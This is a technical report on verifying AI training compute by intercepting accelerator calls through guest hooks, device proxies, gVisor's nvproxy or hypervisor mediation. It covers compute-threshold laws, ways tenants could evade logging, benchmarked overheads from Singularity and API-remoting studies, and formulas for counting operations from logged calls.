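# Intercepting accelerator calls at the hypervisor to verify AI training compute

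## How programs reach accelerators, and who wants their work counted

Developers train large AI models on accelerators such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which are chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI workloads. The training program runs on a host processor and sends instructions to the accelerators through software calls. In a rented data center, the program often runs in a guest, meaning a virtual machine or a container. The hypervisor is the privileged software that runs virtual machines and decides which devices each can reach. If a layer at the hypervisor intercepted the calls and stored them with their arguments and times, the resulting call record might show how much computation a training run used. Several governments now impose legal duties based on that amount, and they mostly rely on developers to report it truthfully.

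Whether a call record could do better depends first on the route that an instruction takes.

### The path of one matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training. A single line of a training script can multiply two square matrices of 4,096 rows each. By the usual count, this takes $2 \times 4096^3$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{11}$, operations, half multiplications and half additions.

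That line calls a framework, a library such as PyTorch that supplies the building blocks of neural networks. The framework checks the shapes and number formats of the matrices and passes the job to a vendor library, a set of routines the chip's maker has tuned for its hardware (on Nvidia's GPUs, usually cuBLAS). The matrices' dimensions are still explicit arguments in this call. The vendor library then picks a compute kernel, a small program that runs on the accelerator, and starts it with a launch call. The launch call identifies the kernel, sets the number and grouping of the parallel threads that will run it, and carries a block of arguments that includes the matrices' memory addresses. It has no field for the type of operation or the matrices' dimensions, so anyone who reads it has to work these out from the kernel and its arguments.

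The driver, the vendor's software for controlling the device, then translates the launch into commands in the chip's format. One part of the driver runs in the operating system and sets up memory and queues when the program starts. Another part runs inside the training program's process and writes each launch into a command queue, which is memory that both the host processor and the chip can read. It then writes to a device register called a doorbell to signal that new work is waiting. The chip fetches the commands, divides the work among its processing units and stores the result in its own memory.

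On Nvidia's GPUs, the operating system takes no part in an ordinary launch once setup is over, so a log inside the operating system can miss launches. The launch call normally returns before the chip has done the work, so the time of the call is not the time of the computation.

### Four ways to give a guest a GPU

How much of this traffic reaches the hypervisor depends on how the data center has virtualized the GPU.

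In **emulation**, the hypervisor gives the guest an imitation device, and the host's CPU does the work in software. Every command passes through the hypervisor, but nobody would train a large model this way because it is too slow. Graphics may run at as little as 3 percent of native speed. Makers also keep the internals of new GPUs secret, which rules out a faithful imitation.

In **API remoting**, a substitute library in the guest catches the program's accelerator calls and forwards them to another process or machine. The receiving process, called the device proxy, has sole access to the accelerator and executes the calls for the guest. Microsoft's cluster scheduler Singularity uses a device proxy. The substitute library has to cover every call that programs use, and Belkhiri and Dagenais (2024) note in *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* that it needs frequent updates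 as GPU frameworks change. Graphics programs with many drawing calls per frame have run at 12 to 86 percent of native speed under remoting. That range is probably a poor guide to training, where a single call can start far more work.

**Fixed passthrough** gives one guest direct and exclusive control of a physical GPU. The hypervisor uses address-translation hardware in the host processor to confine the device to that guest's memory, and the guest's driver then writes directly to the real command queue. Programs run at 96 to 100 percent of native speed. The hypervisor still controls which guest holds which chip and for how long, but no launches pass through it. Belkhiri and Dagenais give Google Cloud as their example of a provider using this method.

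**Mediated passthrough** lets several guests share one GPU at near-native speed, each with its own region of memory, while the host controls the sharing. Products vary a good deal in how much passes through host software. Intel's GVT-g sends guest requests through a module in the host's operating system. Products that use SR-IOV, a hardware feature that lets one device present itself as several virtual ones, can give each guest a virtual device to control directly.

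Belkhiri and Dagenais used GVT-g to log virtual machines' GPU requests from the host, without installing anything inside the virtual machines. They added tracepoints, which write a timestamped event whenever execution passes them, to the GVT-g module and combined these with tracepoints already in Intel's host driver. One event records when a request joins the queue of the guest's virtual GPU, and another records when GVT-g forwards the request to the host driver. Further events follow the request to the hardware and mark its completion.

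This log resembles a call record in form, but it was made to find performance bottlenecks among guests that had no reason to hide anything. Its events show when a request moved, not how much arithmetic the request contained. GVT-g is also an Intel technology that, according to the researchers, cloud providers have not widely adopted. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a host can log a guest's GPU requests without the guest's help, but it does not establish whether a host can count operations on the chips that developers use for large training runs.

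### Why governments count operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in a computer's format for fractions. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) Reaching $10^{26}$ FLOP, the threshold in several American laws, would take roughly $7 \times 10^{14}$ multiplications of the 4,096-row matrices above.

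Lawmakers would presumably regulate danger directly if they had an agreed measure of it. Compute has practical advantages as a substitute, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes as three properties: it is detectable, because training needs physical sites that draw a lot of power; excludable, because states can restrict access to advanced chips; and quantifiable. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) adds that new capabilities, and the risks that come with them, are likely to appear first in models that need a great deal of compute. A high compute threshold also exempts small developers.

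The European Union's AI Act has the lowest of the current training-compute thresholds. According to Ansari, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the developer must then meet extra requirements, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ "integer or floating-point operations". Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the total as including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A counter would therefore have to include integer arithmetic and add up the work from every run that trains or materially modifies the same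 model.

Illinois and New York follow on January 1, 2027. Illinois enacted its law, SB 315, in July 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of California's act and New York's amended RAISE Act. New York has already opened a portal where large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must register by that date, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of covered models, those above $10^{26}$ FLOP, at a handful in mid-2026, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

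No federal compute threshold binds American developers. President Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later executive order set up a voluntary regime for frontier models and, according to Crowell & Moring, left the compute figure to the director of the National Security Agency. According to Tam's *United States*, bills for mandatory federal rules were still pending in late November 2026.

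These compute thresholds have known weaknesses as measures of risk. Ansari points out that a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated when the compute behind leading systems doubles about every six months. Ansari also describes four loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: a developer can fine-tune an existing model without crossing the threshold, transfer abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, enlarge a model after training it below the threshold, or shift computation from training to use. Some of these loopholes come from what a law counts, so more accurate counting would not close them.

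A counter could help with the narrower problem of checking the compute totals that developers report. In April 2026, Ansari compared the European, American federal and British approaches and found that all relied on self-reported figures and none had an independent technical means of checking them. The newer state laws do provide for some outside scrutiny. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. But to check the compute total, which determines whether a developer falls under the law at all, an auditor would need evidence from the machines.

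### What compute providers could record and verify

Heim and colleagues propose getting that evidence from compute providers, the firms that make data-center hardware available for AI work. Providers would act as intermediaries between developers and regulators, much as banks do in enforcing money-laundering rules. They would also have security and enforcement duties, but only their record keeping and verification duties bear on counting compute. As record keepers, they would store data on customers and their hardware use, most of which they already collect for billing and maintenance. As verifiers, they would check customers' claims. For example, if a developer declared that it had used its chips for several small models rather than one large one, the provider would test whether the recorded usage fit that claim.

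The paper divides verification, apart from confirming the customer's identity, into the following tasks and rates each on what providers could do at the time of writing.

| Task | What the provider establishes | Rating by Heim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Workload classification | What kind of job is running, such as large-scale training or inference (the use of a finished model) | Likely feasible for large-scale pre-training and inference |
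| Compute accounting | How many operations a customer or workload consumed | Feasible, with several possible approaches |
| Detailed workload verification | Facts about the code or data, such as which dataset or model architecture the customer used | Not possible without directly observing customer code or data |

They rate record keeping itself "highly feasible".

The evidence for workload classification comes from fairly easy test conditions. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to stand out by its tens of thousands of accelerators, steady throughput, regular patterns of communication between chips and little outside network traffic. They cite classifiers, trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 accelerator jobs, that told AI workloads apart across ten model architectures with 95 percent accuracy. They caution that researchers mostly ran the labeled jobs themselves,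 on few hardware configurations, and that a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a false positive means a report to a regulator. Two years later, Ansari found no systematic test of such classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

Compute accounting concerns magnitude, and a provider can attempt it without knowing what the job is. A theoretical compute budget rests on what the customer could have done with the hardware:

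$$C = N \times P \times t \times u$$

Here $N$ is the number of accelerators, $P$ is the peak speed of each in operations per second, $t$ is how long the customer held them, and $u$ is the assumed utilization, the fraction of peak speed that real work achieves. Billing records supply $N$ and $t$. Heim and colleagues calculate that a customer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs for 90 days, at 34 percent utilization, to reach $10^{26}$ operations.

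That example also shows how uncertain such an estimate is. The figures imply a peak of about $6.3 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second per chip. Nvidia lists roughly $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ for the fastest H100 in dense 16-bit arithmetic, at which about 38,000 chips would be enough. The choice of $u$ matters even more. Heim and colleagues treat the theoretical budget as an upper limit on what a customer could have used, but that holds only if $u$ equals 1, and at full utilization the same 60,000 chips would yield nearly three times as many operations. A regulator who wants a safe bound therefore has to assume full utilization, which makes the bound loose, and a developer whose bound lies above the threshold may well have trained nothing that crosses it.

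An empirical compute budget uses hardware measurements instead of assumptions. A provider might multiply each accelerator's measured utilization by its peak speed and its time in use, read the chips' performance counters, or estimate the work from memory traffic or power draw. This too gives an upper bound for any one training run, since some of the operations may have served other purposes. Heim and colleagues mention the hypervisor only in passing here, saying that measurements of a node (a single computer in the cluster) might come "from a hypervisor or other privileged software".

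A call record would be another kind of empirical measurement. It would describe the work that software requested, whereas utilization figures and power readings describe how hard the hardware was running. The extra detail might allow a tighter count, but it would also reduce confidentiality. Matrix dimensions reveal the widths of a model's layers, which are hyperparameters (design settings of the model), and Heim and colleagues list hyperparameters among the information that providers, by design, typically cannot retain or inspect. A call record precise enough to count operations could therefore involve a provider in some detailed workload verification, to which customers would object.

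No published system appears to intercept accelerator calls to verify training compute. Ansari reviewed the governance literature from 2022 to 2026 and consolidated its proposals into 20 mechanisms. These include billing records, workload classifiers, power monitoring and on-chip meters that would count operations, but not call interception. The survey covers hardware-level proposals, so a software scheme could have fallen outside its scope, and the absence of one is decent but not conclusive evidence of a gap. Systems papers test what host software can catch, and governance papers explain why a count is wanted, but for now it is an inference that the tested methods can provide that count.

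### Tenant and operator

How far anyone should trust a call record depends on who might want to falsify it, and on what that party controls.

The tenant is the customer who rents the accelerators and controls the software in the guest. A dishonest tenant can modify the framework, disguise its compute kernels or spread a training run over several accounts. Heim and colleagues compare such tactics to "structuring" in finance, where someone breaks up one large payment to stay under a bank's reporting limit. They want providers to estimate the rate of computation as well as the total, because a customer may command enough throughput for a reportable run even if no single provider hosts all of it. A tenant cannot delete entries from a log on the hypervisor's side unless it breaks out of the guest, but it could keep work out of the log by finding a route to the chip that bypasses the interception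 layer. The main worry is therefore completeness, the property that no accelerator work is missing from the call record.

The operator owns or runs the data center and controls the hypervisor, so it can edit the log, switch off logging on selected machines, or keep a building full of accelerators undisclosed. Often the operator and the developer are the same company or close partners. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that an AI company should not escape the rules by labeling its usage internal. But applying the rules to internal usage would not give a verifier (the regulator, auditor or treaty partner who must be convinced) a reason to believe a log that the developer's own staff could have rewritten.

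The two cases can require conflicting designs. Confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a guest's memory against the hypervisor, protects an honest tenant from a prying operator, but it can also hide a dishonest tenant's calls from an honest operator. An adversary's resources matter as well as its control of the machine. Ansari distinguishes commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states, and argues that verification hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, because no device will withstand every attack. A call record would have to withstand both a cloud customer that under-reports its compute and a government that runs its own data center under a treaty, but the government would own the machine that writes the record.

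## Choosing where to intercept the calls, and what it costs

Suppose for now that the operator is honest and the tenant may want to hide work. The operator can intercept accelerator calls at four points between the training program and the chip: in a library inside the guest, in a device proxy, at the system calls into the vendor's driver, or in the hypervisor. Intercepting calls closer to the program generally reveals more about the arithmetic but is easier for the tenant to bypass. A device proxy can avoid this trade-off, but only if the hypervisor leaves the guest no other way to reach the accelerator.

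### A hook inside the guest

The easiest option to install is a hook, a library that the operating system's loader puts in front of the vendor's library so that the hook receives the program's calls first. On Linux, the operator can name the hook in the LD_PRELOAD environment variable or in a system file. The hook can record each function and its arguments before passing the call on.

HAMi, an open-source project for sharing GPUs among containers, uses such a hook on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Most programs call CUDA's runtime library, which in turn calls a lower-level driver library. According to HAMi's design notes, its hook sits between the two. There it can intercept calls even from the many programs that carry a private copy of the runtime library inside their executables. A preloaded hook cannot replace that copy, but the copy still has to call the driver library.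 HAMi uses the hook to limit each container's memory and share of processing time, and to monitor utilization. A similar hook could record the calls. Cozystack's *GPU Sharing with HAMi* and Alauda's *HAMi on NVIDIA GPU* document two container platforms that load HAMi's library into workloads' containers.

The tenant can bypass a hook that runs in its own process, so verification can't rely on the hook as a security boundary. In a setup example that HAMi publishes with its code, the container receives the hook along with the real GPU device files, which are the entries through which software opens a device. A program that uses these files directly gets the GPU without passing through the hook. The tenant also controls the process in which the hook runs and could disable it there. Alauda's instructions for confirming that the hook is active have the administrator run a command inside the container,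 where a hostile tenant could have changed the software that produces the answer. None of this matters much if the aim is to divide GPUs among users with no particular reason to cheat.

Hooks can miss the calls of cooperative programs too. *SigmaTrace* (2026), which describes a tool for observing communication between machines, reports that preloading is not enough to intercept calls to CUDA's driver library, because programs find most of the library's functions through internal, undocumented tables. The tool therefore intercepts the two functions that give out these tables and replaces selected entries with its own. A verifier would need to know how a hook handles the tables before treating the hook's record as complete.

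Interception binds a hostile tenant only if the guest has no other route to the device, and only software with more privilege than the guest can guarantee that. For a virtual machine, this is the hypervisor, which can withhold the accelerator and give the guest a channel to the interception layer instead. (For a container, the host's operating system has to do the same job.)

### A device proxy outside the guest

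API remoting can meet this condition, because only the device proxy needs access to the accelerator. A tenant who deletes the substitute library in the guest gains nothing, since the program then loses its access to the accelerator. Rewriting the library does not help much either, because the proxy can still log the calls it executes. The record should therefore be kept on the proxy's side of the channel, so that it does not depend on trusting code in the guest.

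*AVEC* (2021) describes GViM, a 2009 system that intercepted CUDA calls inside a virtual machine and sent them to a privileged part of the host for execution. This is close to what a verifier would want. rCUDA, from the Universitat Politècnica de València, applied the idea to clusters where only some machines have GPUs. Its wrapper library forwards runtime calls over the network to a service that starts a separate server process for each remote request. Cricket, an open-source system, can also save and restore a running program, and researchers have since used it as a test bed. According to *Topology-Aware Virtualization over Inter-Core Connected Neural Processing Units* (2025), this kind of forwarding requires no hardware support, and developers have implemented it both in the CUDA layer and lower down in the driver.

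A proxy receives calls with their names and arguments, so its log could hold about as much detail as a hook's. With either, someone would have to interpret the arguments of each launch before counting anything.

### The driver's system calls

Google's gVisor is a sandbox for containers. Its sentry process handles system calls from the container's software, so they do not go straight to the host's operating system. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes nvproxy, a component for GPUs. When a program makes an ioctl, a system call for device-specific requests, the sentry copies the parameters into its own memory, translates any pointers and file references in them, and makes the same request to Nvidia's driver on the host. Filters block any request not on a list of supported ones.

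A tenant cannot easily avoid this layer, since its software has to make these requests to set up the GPU. However, little passes through it, because ordinary launches on Nvidia's GPUs do not involve the operating system. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026) names memory mapping as one of the actions that do become system calls. A log at nvproxy would show when a program opened a GPU and mapped memory, but it would contain few if any of the launches. It therefore could not supply a count of operations, though it could support an estimate based on chips and hours and might expose a guest that used undeclared accelerators.

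nvproxy also leaves most of the checking to Nvidia. It forwards requests with minimal intervention and, as gVisor's documentation states, does not validate the buffers that the GPU reads and writes directly. Google Kubernetes Engine, the company's container service, is the main environment for it, and the range of drivers that nvproxy supports follows the range available there.

### Mediation by the hypervisor

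Host software that divides one GPU among several guests can intercept their requests, as Intel's GVT-g did in the logging experiment by Belkhiri and Dagenais. A guest cannot avoid such software unless it breaks out of its virtual machine. *Topology-Aware Virtualization over Inter-Core Connected Neural Processing Units* contrasts two other methods of sharing: time-slicing, in which a software scheduler gives guests turns on the GPU, and Nvidia's multi-instance GPU feature, which splits the chip in hardware into as many as seven virtual GPUs. If the hypervisor assigns each virtual GPU to a virtual machine by passthrough, it has no launches to record. A time-slicing scheduler could at least record how long each guest held the chip, but that is again a measure of time.

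To record launches at this level, the hypervisor would have to interrupt the guest at each write to the doorbell and read the waiting commands. On Nvidia hardware, a closed-source library writes those commands. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams* is an attempt to recover the commands that CUDA calls produce, so decoding them is still a research problem. For counting operations, a device proxy looks like the most practical of the four interception points, provided the hypervisor prevents the guest from accessing the accelerator directly.

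### How Singularity forwards calls

Microsoft's Singularity is the best-documented case of a large company building a device proxy for training. *Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu et al., 2022) describes a scheduling service for AI jobs, designed for a fleet of hundreds of thousands of accelerators. The service is meant to pause a job, move it to other machines or run it on fewer GPUs without any change to the customer's code. This requires separating the job from the accelerator, which the scheduler does by intercepting the job's accelerator calls.

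Singularity runs one proxy process for each accelerator and preloads a small client library into the customer's program to catch its calls. One kind of interceptor, the dispatch interceptor, packs a call's arguments into a message and places it in memory shared with the proxy. The proxy reads the message, executes the call on the accelerator and returns the result. The dispatch interceptor works the same way whatever the call does, and a code generator can produce it from the vendor's header files with a few annotations.

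The second kind, the semantics-aware interceptor, contains custom logic for calls whose meaning matters for scheduling. It handles memory allocation, communication between accelerators, and synchronization. Because the proxy takes over memory allocation, it can track which parts of the GPU's memory are in use. A single call can pass through interceptors of both kinds.

Singularity intercepts the low-level call that launches a compute kernel, because libraries with custom kernels eventually go through it. New libraries of this kind appear all the time, and Shukla and colleagues considered it impractical to write interceptors for each one. They wanted the layer to be complete and easy to maintain. A verifier would also want completeness, so the argument for hooking the launch call carries over. However, their example, cudaLaunchKernel, belongs to CUDA's runtime library, and a program can also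 call the launch function of the driver library below it, so a call record would have to cover both.

Forwarding every call to another process might seem expensive. Shukla and colleagues measured the average time per minibatch, the portion of training data that a model processes before each update of its weights, with and without the proxy. They used servers with Nvidia V100 GPUs. These are their results for the larger configuration of each model:

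| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Seconds per minibatch, no proxy | Change in time with proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 109 million | 16 | 0.42 | 0% |
| DenseNet169 | 14 million | 16 | 0.29 | +2.9% |
| PyramidNet | 24 million | 16 | 0.27 | −4.2% |
| ResNet50 | 26 million | 16 | 0.21 | +2.1% |
| InternalQ (Microsoft) | 355 million | 16 | 0.72 | 0% |
| GPT-2 | 1.8 billion | 32 | 1.86 | −5.0% |
| InternalT (Microsoft) | 8 billion | 32 | 7.12 | −2.3% |

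The worst case is 2.9 percent slower and the best is 5.0 percent faster. The gains come from optimizations that the proxy made possible, not from interception itself. The main one is that a launch call returns to the program immediately and the client collects any error report later. The table gives averages without a measure of spread, so I would not read much into differences of two or three percent.

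Singularity also shows that the log's position in the proxy matters. When several workers of one job share a GPU, they would all compute the same weight update, so the proxy runs the update for one worker and drops the matching launches from the others. A log of the calls arriving at the proxy would count those dropped launches, which a log of the calls it issues to the chip would leave out. Singularity already keeps a small log of calls that create lasting state, such as contexts and streams (ordered queues of GPU work), so that it can replay them after moving a job, but this is far from a full record of launches.

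### Why forwarding can cost so little

A single forwarded call is much slower than a local one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Network Requirements for GPU API Remoting in AI Applications*, extended Cricket and timed individual calls on an A100 GPU. Without optimization, calls were 3.6 to 58 times slower when forwarded through shared memory to a proxy on the same machine, and 3.9 to 102 times slower when forwarded over RDMA, fast networking that lets one machine read and write another's memory directly.

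Whole applications suffer much less, because the program does not have to wait for most calls. The researchers model the delay that remoting adds to a single call as follows:

$$C_{\text{async}} = S + \frac{R}{2} + \frac{D}{B} \qquad\qquad C_{\text{sync}} = S + R + \frac{D}{B}$$

Here $S$ is the software time needed to pack and send the call, $R$ is the round-trip time to the proxy, $D$ is the size of the arguments and $B$ is the bandwidth. The first formula is for asynchronous calls, where the program continues after sending the request, and the second is for synchronous calls, where it waits for a reply. The arguments are usually small, around 64 bytes, so the last term hardly matters. An asynchronous call also saves the program the time a local call would have taken, and this can outweigh the added delay while the GPU is busy with earlier work.

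Wang and colleagues therefore tried to make as few calls synchronous as possible. Launches are asynchronous by design, and earlier systems sent them in batches to reduce the number of messages. The GPU can sit idle while a batch fills, so they send each call immediately and allow many outstanding requests at once. The network connection keeps the requests in order.

Calls that create something on the GPU, such as a buffer or a matrix description, are harder to handle because they must return an identifier to the program. The client library creates a stand-in, called a shadow descriptor, and returns its identifier immediately while the real request travels to the proxy. If later calls use the stand-in's identifier, the proxy replaces it with the real one. The client can also answer simple queries from its own copy of the GPU's state, without contacting the proxy.

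Of the 44,249 calls in GPT-2 inference, 38,145 were synchronous at first and 511 were afterwards, with the client answering the other 37,634 locally. With a round trip of 5 microseconds, the time spent waiting for replies would fall from about 0.19 seconds to under 3 milliseconds. The proxy's log would omit the calls answered locally, but this would not harm compute accounting, since a query such as "which device is active?" does no arithmetic on the accelerator.

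Wang and colleagues report an overhead of at most 6 percent for applications on fast networks, with some running 1 to 14 percent faster than without remoting. But in their own results, remoting slowed BERT training on a V100 over RDMA by about 11 percent, from 55.8 to 62.0 milliseconds per iteration. Without the optimizations, each iteration took 172.7 milliseconds. With the proxy on the same machine, which is the more natural arrangement for a hypervisor, optimized training ranged from 5.6 percent faster to 3.9 percent slower across three models and two types of GPU.

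These results depend on low network latency. When the researchers raised the simulated latency from 5 to 100 microseconds, the slowdown in BERT training grew from 1.8 to 209.3 percent. The same delay also slows faster GPUs by a larger percentage, because their computations take less time.

### Less favorable results from 2025 and 2026

More recent measurements are less encouraging, though each was made under conditions that differ from those in a large training cluster. In *GPU-Virt-Bench*, VG and PS (2025) tested HAMi's hook on one A100 and found that it raised launch call time from 4.2 to 15.3 microseconds and cut overall throughput by 18.5 percent. They used synthetic workloads and also develop a rival product, for which they report a loss of 9.2 percent.

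HAMi's hook runs inside the program's own process, yet it appears to add more delay than Singularity's forwarding to another process. Intercepting a call took HAMi only 85 nanoseconds, so almost all of the extra 11 microseconds per launch must come from other work, such as checking quotas and limiting the rate of launches. A hook that only recorded calls would probably add far less delay, although nobody in this comparison tested one.

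*CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková et al., 2025) measured Cricket's overhead when training a neural network with 10 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output. The overhead was significant and grew with the length of training. A network this small gives the GPU almost no work per call, so it is close to the worst case for any interception layer. The result is therefore weak evidence about overhead in training where one launch multiplies matrices with thousands of rows.

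*Gleam* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) forwarded calls across an ordinary local network of 1 gigabit per second, so that laptops could borrow GPUs from nearby workstations. In the first prototype, a language model with 3 billion parameters took 9.10 seconds through remoting, against 4.04 seconds on the server's own GPU. Loading the weights of larger models took around 150 seconds instead of 2. The finished system was 1.4 to 24.2 times as efficient as earlier remoting systems in their tests. The main lesson for verification is that a proxy may be fast enough in the same machine or rack as the guest, but adds too much delay across a slow network.

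### Scale, hardware and hostile tenants

The most favorable published training results come from jobs on at most 32 GPUs. Stoyanov and colleagues cite a training run for Meta's Llama 3.1 that used 16,000 GPUs, 500 times as many, and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. In such a run, workers regularly wait for one another, so a delay in one proxy can delay the rest, and each proxy is another component that can fail. Singularity is intended for a fleet far larger than 32 GPUs, but a large fleet can run many modest jobs. Wang and colleagues used one GPU at a time and note that remoting across several would also require intercepting and coordinating the communication between them.

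The hardware is also old, with the V100 dating from 2017 and the A100 from 2020. Newer chips finish each kernel sooner, so interception overhead takes up a larger share of the runtime. Larger models reduce that share because their kernels contain more work. The published figures do not show which effect is larger on current accelerators.

These benchmarks also do not include a tenant who is trying to avoid being recorded. Shukla and colleagues assume that any interaction with an accelerator has to go through specific libraries. This is generally true of ordinary programs, but a hostile tenant could write one that bypasses those libraries. Their proxy has its own address space, which is useful for moving jobs, but they do not present it as protection against the tenant. A verifier would want the proxy to run outside the tenant's virtual machine and treat every message from it as potentially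 malicious. The RDMA results give some idea of the overhead of a more distant proxy, but they do not measure the overhead of crossing the virtual machine's boundary.

These systems forward calls, and storing a record of them would add overhead. In Wang and colleagues' profile of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, about 173,000 calls still went to the proxy after optimization, in a run that took roughly five seconds on an A100. If each record took 64 bytes, logging calls at that rate would produce around 190 gigabytes per GPU per day. Training a large model would probably generate fewer calls per second, and the log should compress well because training repeats nearly the same sequence of calls at each step, but an operator would still have to plan for the volume.

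### Keeping up with the vendor

An interception layer has to keep up with interfaces that the chip's maker can change. The evidence on how much work this takes is mixed. Shukla and colleagues ran Singularity with three versions of PyTorch and three of CUDA, and call the effort for each new version negligible. But the trial covered a short period, since the PyTorch versions, 1.6 to 1.8, came out within a year of one another. Other projects have had more interfaces to maintain. Gleam intercepts more than 1,000 CUDA functions from six libraries. rCUDA's stable release of July 2020 supports CUDA 9.0, which Nvidia had released in 2017.

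Intercepting at the level of system calls is difficult because Nvidia doesn't promise to keep the format of driver requests stable. gVisor's developers therefore have to maintain separate definitions for each driver version, and nvproxy accepts only exact matches. To limit the work, they support only a small set of requests, which they chose by running many GPU workloads and seeing which requests those needed.

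The effect of an outdated interception layer depends on where it sits. nvproxy blocks any request it does not recognize, so the customer's program fails and someone notices. A device proxy would behave similarly if the guest had no accelerator of its own. A hook inside the guest is more dangerous for a verifier, because calls to a new function it does not cover can go straight to the vendor's library. The program then runs normally, and nothing shows that the record is incomplete. With the safer designs, paying customers complain when coverage has a gap, which gives the operator a strong incentive to fix the layer quickly or switch it off.

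The developers of CRIUgpu, who include Nvidia employees, decided to avoid interception altogether. Their system saves and restores running GPU programs, which is the same job that led Microsoft to build a device proxy. Stoyanov and colleagues list six problems with intercepting calls for this purpose, and several would also affect a call record:

- Cricket intercepts only the runtime library, so programs that carry a private copy of it, including standard builds of PyTorch, have to be recompiled first.
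- Programs load some kernels while they run, and the proxy has to extract these from Nvidia's file format, which requires reverse engineering.
- A program can submit a whole graph of operations together instead of launching each kernel separately, which complicates any layer that follows individual launches.

Their other objections are mainly about restoring a program to its exact earlier state, for instance when replayed calculations give slightly different results. A verifier who only reads the log would not face those problems.

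CRIUgpu relies on functions that GPU makers recently added to their drivers. On Nvidia's GPUs, the driver blocks new calls that would change the GPU's state, waits for current work to finish, copies the state out and later restores it. CRIUgpu doesn't intercept calls during normal operation, so it adds no running overhead but also produces no record of the calls. For the same reason, it works whether or not a program carries its own copy of the runtime library.

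Cloud companies have had a commercial reason to build device proxies, so a verifier could hope to add logging to software that the companies already maintained. If the vendor's driver can now save and move jobs by itself, cloud companies have less reason to maintain a proxy, and whoever wants the record may have to maintain it themselves.

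## Turning a record of calls into a count of operations

Suppose a device proxy has logged the name, arguments and time of every call it issued to an accelerator. To count operations from this log, a verifier has to identify the compute kernel each call started, recover the dimensions of the data, use a formula to calculate the number of operations, and add up the results across all the accelerators in the run. Most of the arithmetic in ordinary training is easy to count this way. Counting is harder when customers write their own kernels, and harder still when one call starts more work than can be determined from its arguments.

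### The cost of a matrix multiplication

Multiplying a matrix of $m$ rows and $k$ columns by one of $k$ rows and $n$ columns gives a result with $mn$ entries. Each entry takes $k$ multiplications and about $k$ additions, so the cost is

$$C = 2mnk$$

For example, when one layer of the largest Llama 3.1 model processes 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text), it multiplies an 8,192 × 16,384 matrix by a 16,384 × 53,248 matrix. The formula gives about $1.43 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP for this multiplication.

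If the proxy runs its own copy of cuBLAS outside the guest, the tenant cannot understate a call's dimensions, because the chip computes whatever the call specifies.

Developers often split a multiplication of this size among several chips. With eight chips, each might receive 6,656 columns of the second matrix, and each chip's log would record a call of about $1.79 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP. The verifier can add the eight counts to get the original total without knowing that the calls belong together.

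### What the timing rules out

A kernel's running time limits what a tenant can falsely claim about it. An H100 has a peak of $989 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per second for dense 16-bit arithmetic, so it needs at least 14.5 milliseconds for the multiplication above. A tenant's claim that a custom kernel did this multiplication on an H100 in 5 milliseconds would therefore be false.

A dishonest tenant would more likely understate the work, for instance by saying that a kernel did this multiplication and nothing else. The number of hidden operations $H$ then has a ceiling:

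$$H \le P \times T - C$$

Here $P$ is the chip's peak speed, $T$ is the time the kernel ran and $C$ is the declared number of operations. If the kernel ran for 20 milliseconds, it could have performed at most $5.5 \times 10^{12}$ further operations, or 38 percent of the declared number. Over a whole run the limit is much looser, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At the 34 percent utilization in Heim and colleagues' example, the chips could have performed nearly twice as many hidden operations as declared ones.

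The verifier also has to measure $T$ accurately. Launches are asynchronous and a kernel may wait behind earlier work, so the time from the call to the kernel's completion can be much longer than the kernel's running time. A proxy could get closer to the running time by placing timing markers in the GPU's queue just before and after each kernel. When kernels overlap, the ceiling applies to the chip's total busy time, because adding up separate ceilings would count the overlapping time twice.

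$P$ depends on the number format. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical volume of a proposal for hardware that could prove how developers used their chips, gives the H100's peak for 8-bit integers as $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second. At that speed the example multiplication takes 7.2 milliseconds. A verifier who doesn't know which format a kernel used has to assume the fastest one, which doubles $P$ and so raises the upper limit on hidden work.

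### Calls with a known cost

The most useful classification of accelerator calls comes from work on saving a running GPU program so that it can resume later. *PHOENIXOS* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this without stopping the program. To avoid saving inconsistent data, the system has to know which memory each call reads and writes, and the paper sorts calls by how easily the system can find this out. The same categories help with counting operations, although the last column is an addition to the paper's scheme.

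| Kind of call | Example | Number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Copying memory | cudaMemcpy | None |
| Communication between accelerators | ncclBroadcast | None for copying, and about one addition per number when chips sum their results |
| Computation with a published specification | cublasSgemm | Follows from the arguments, such as $2mnk$ |
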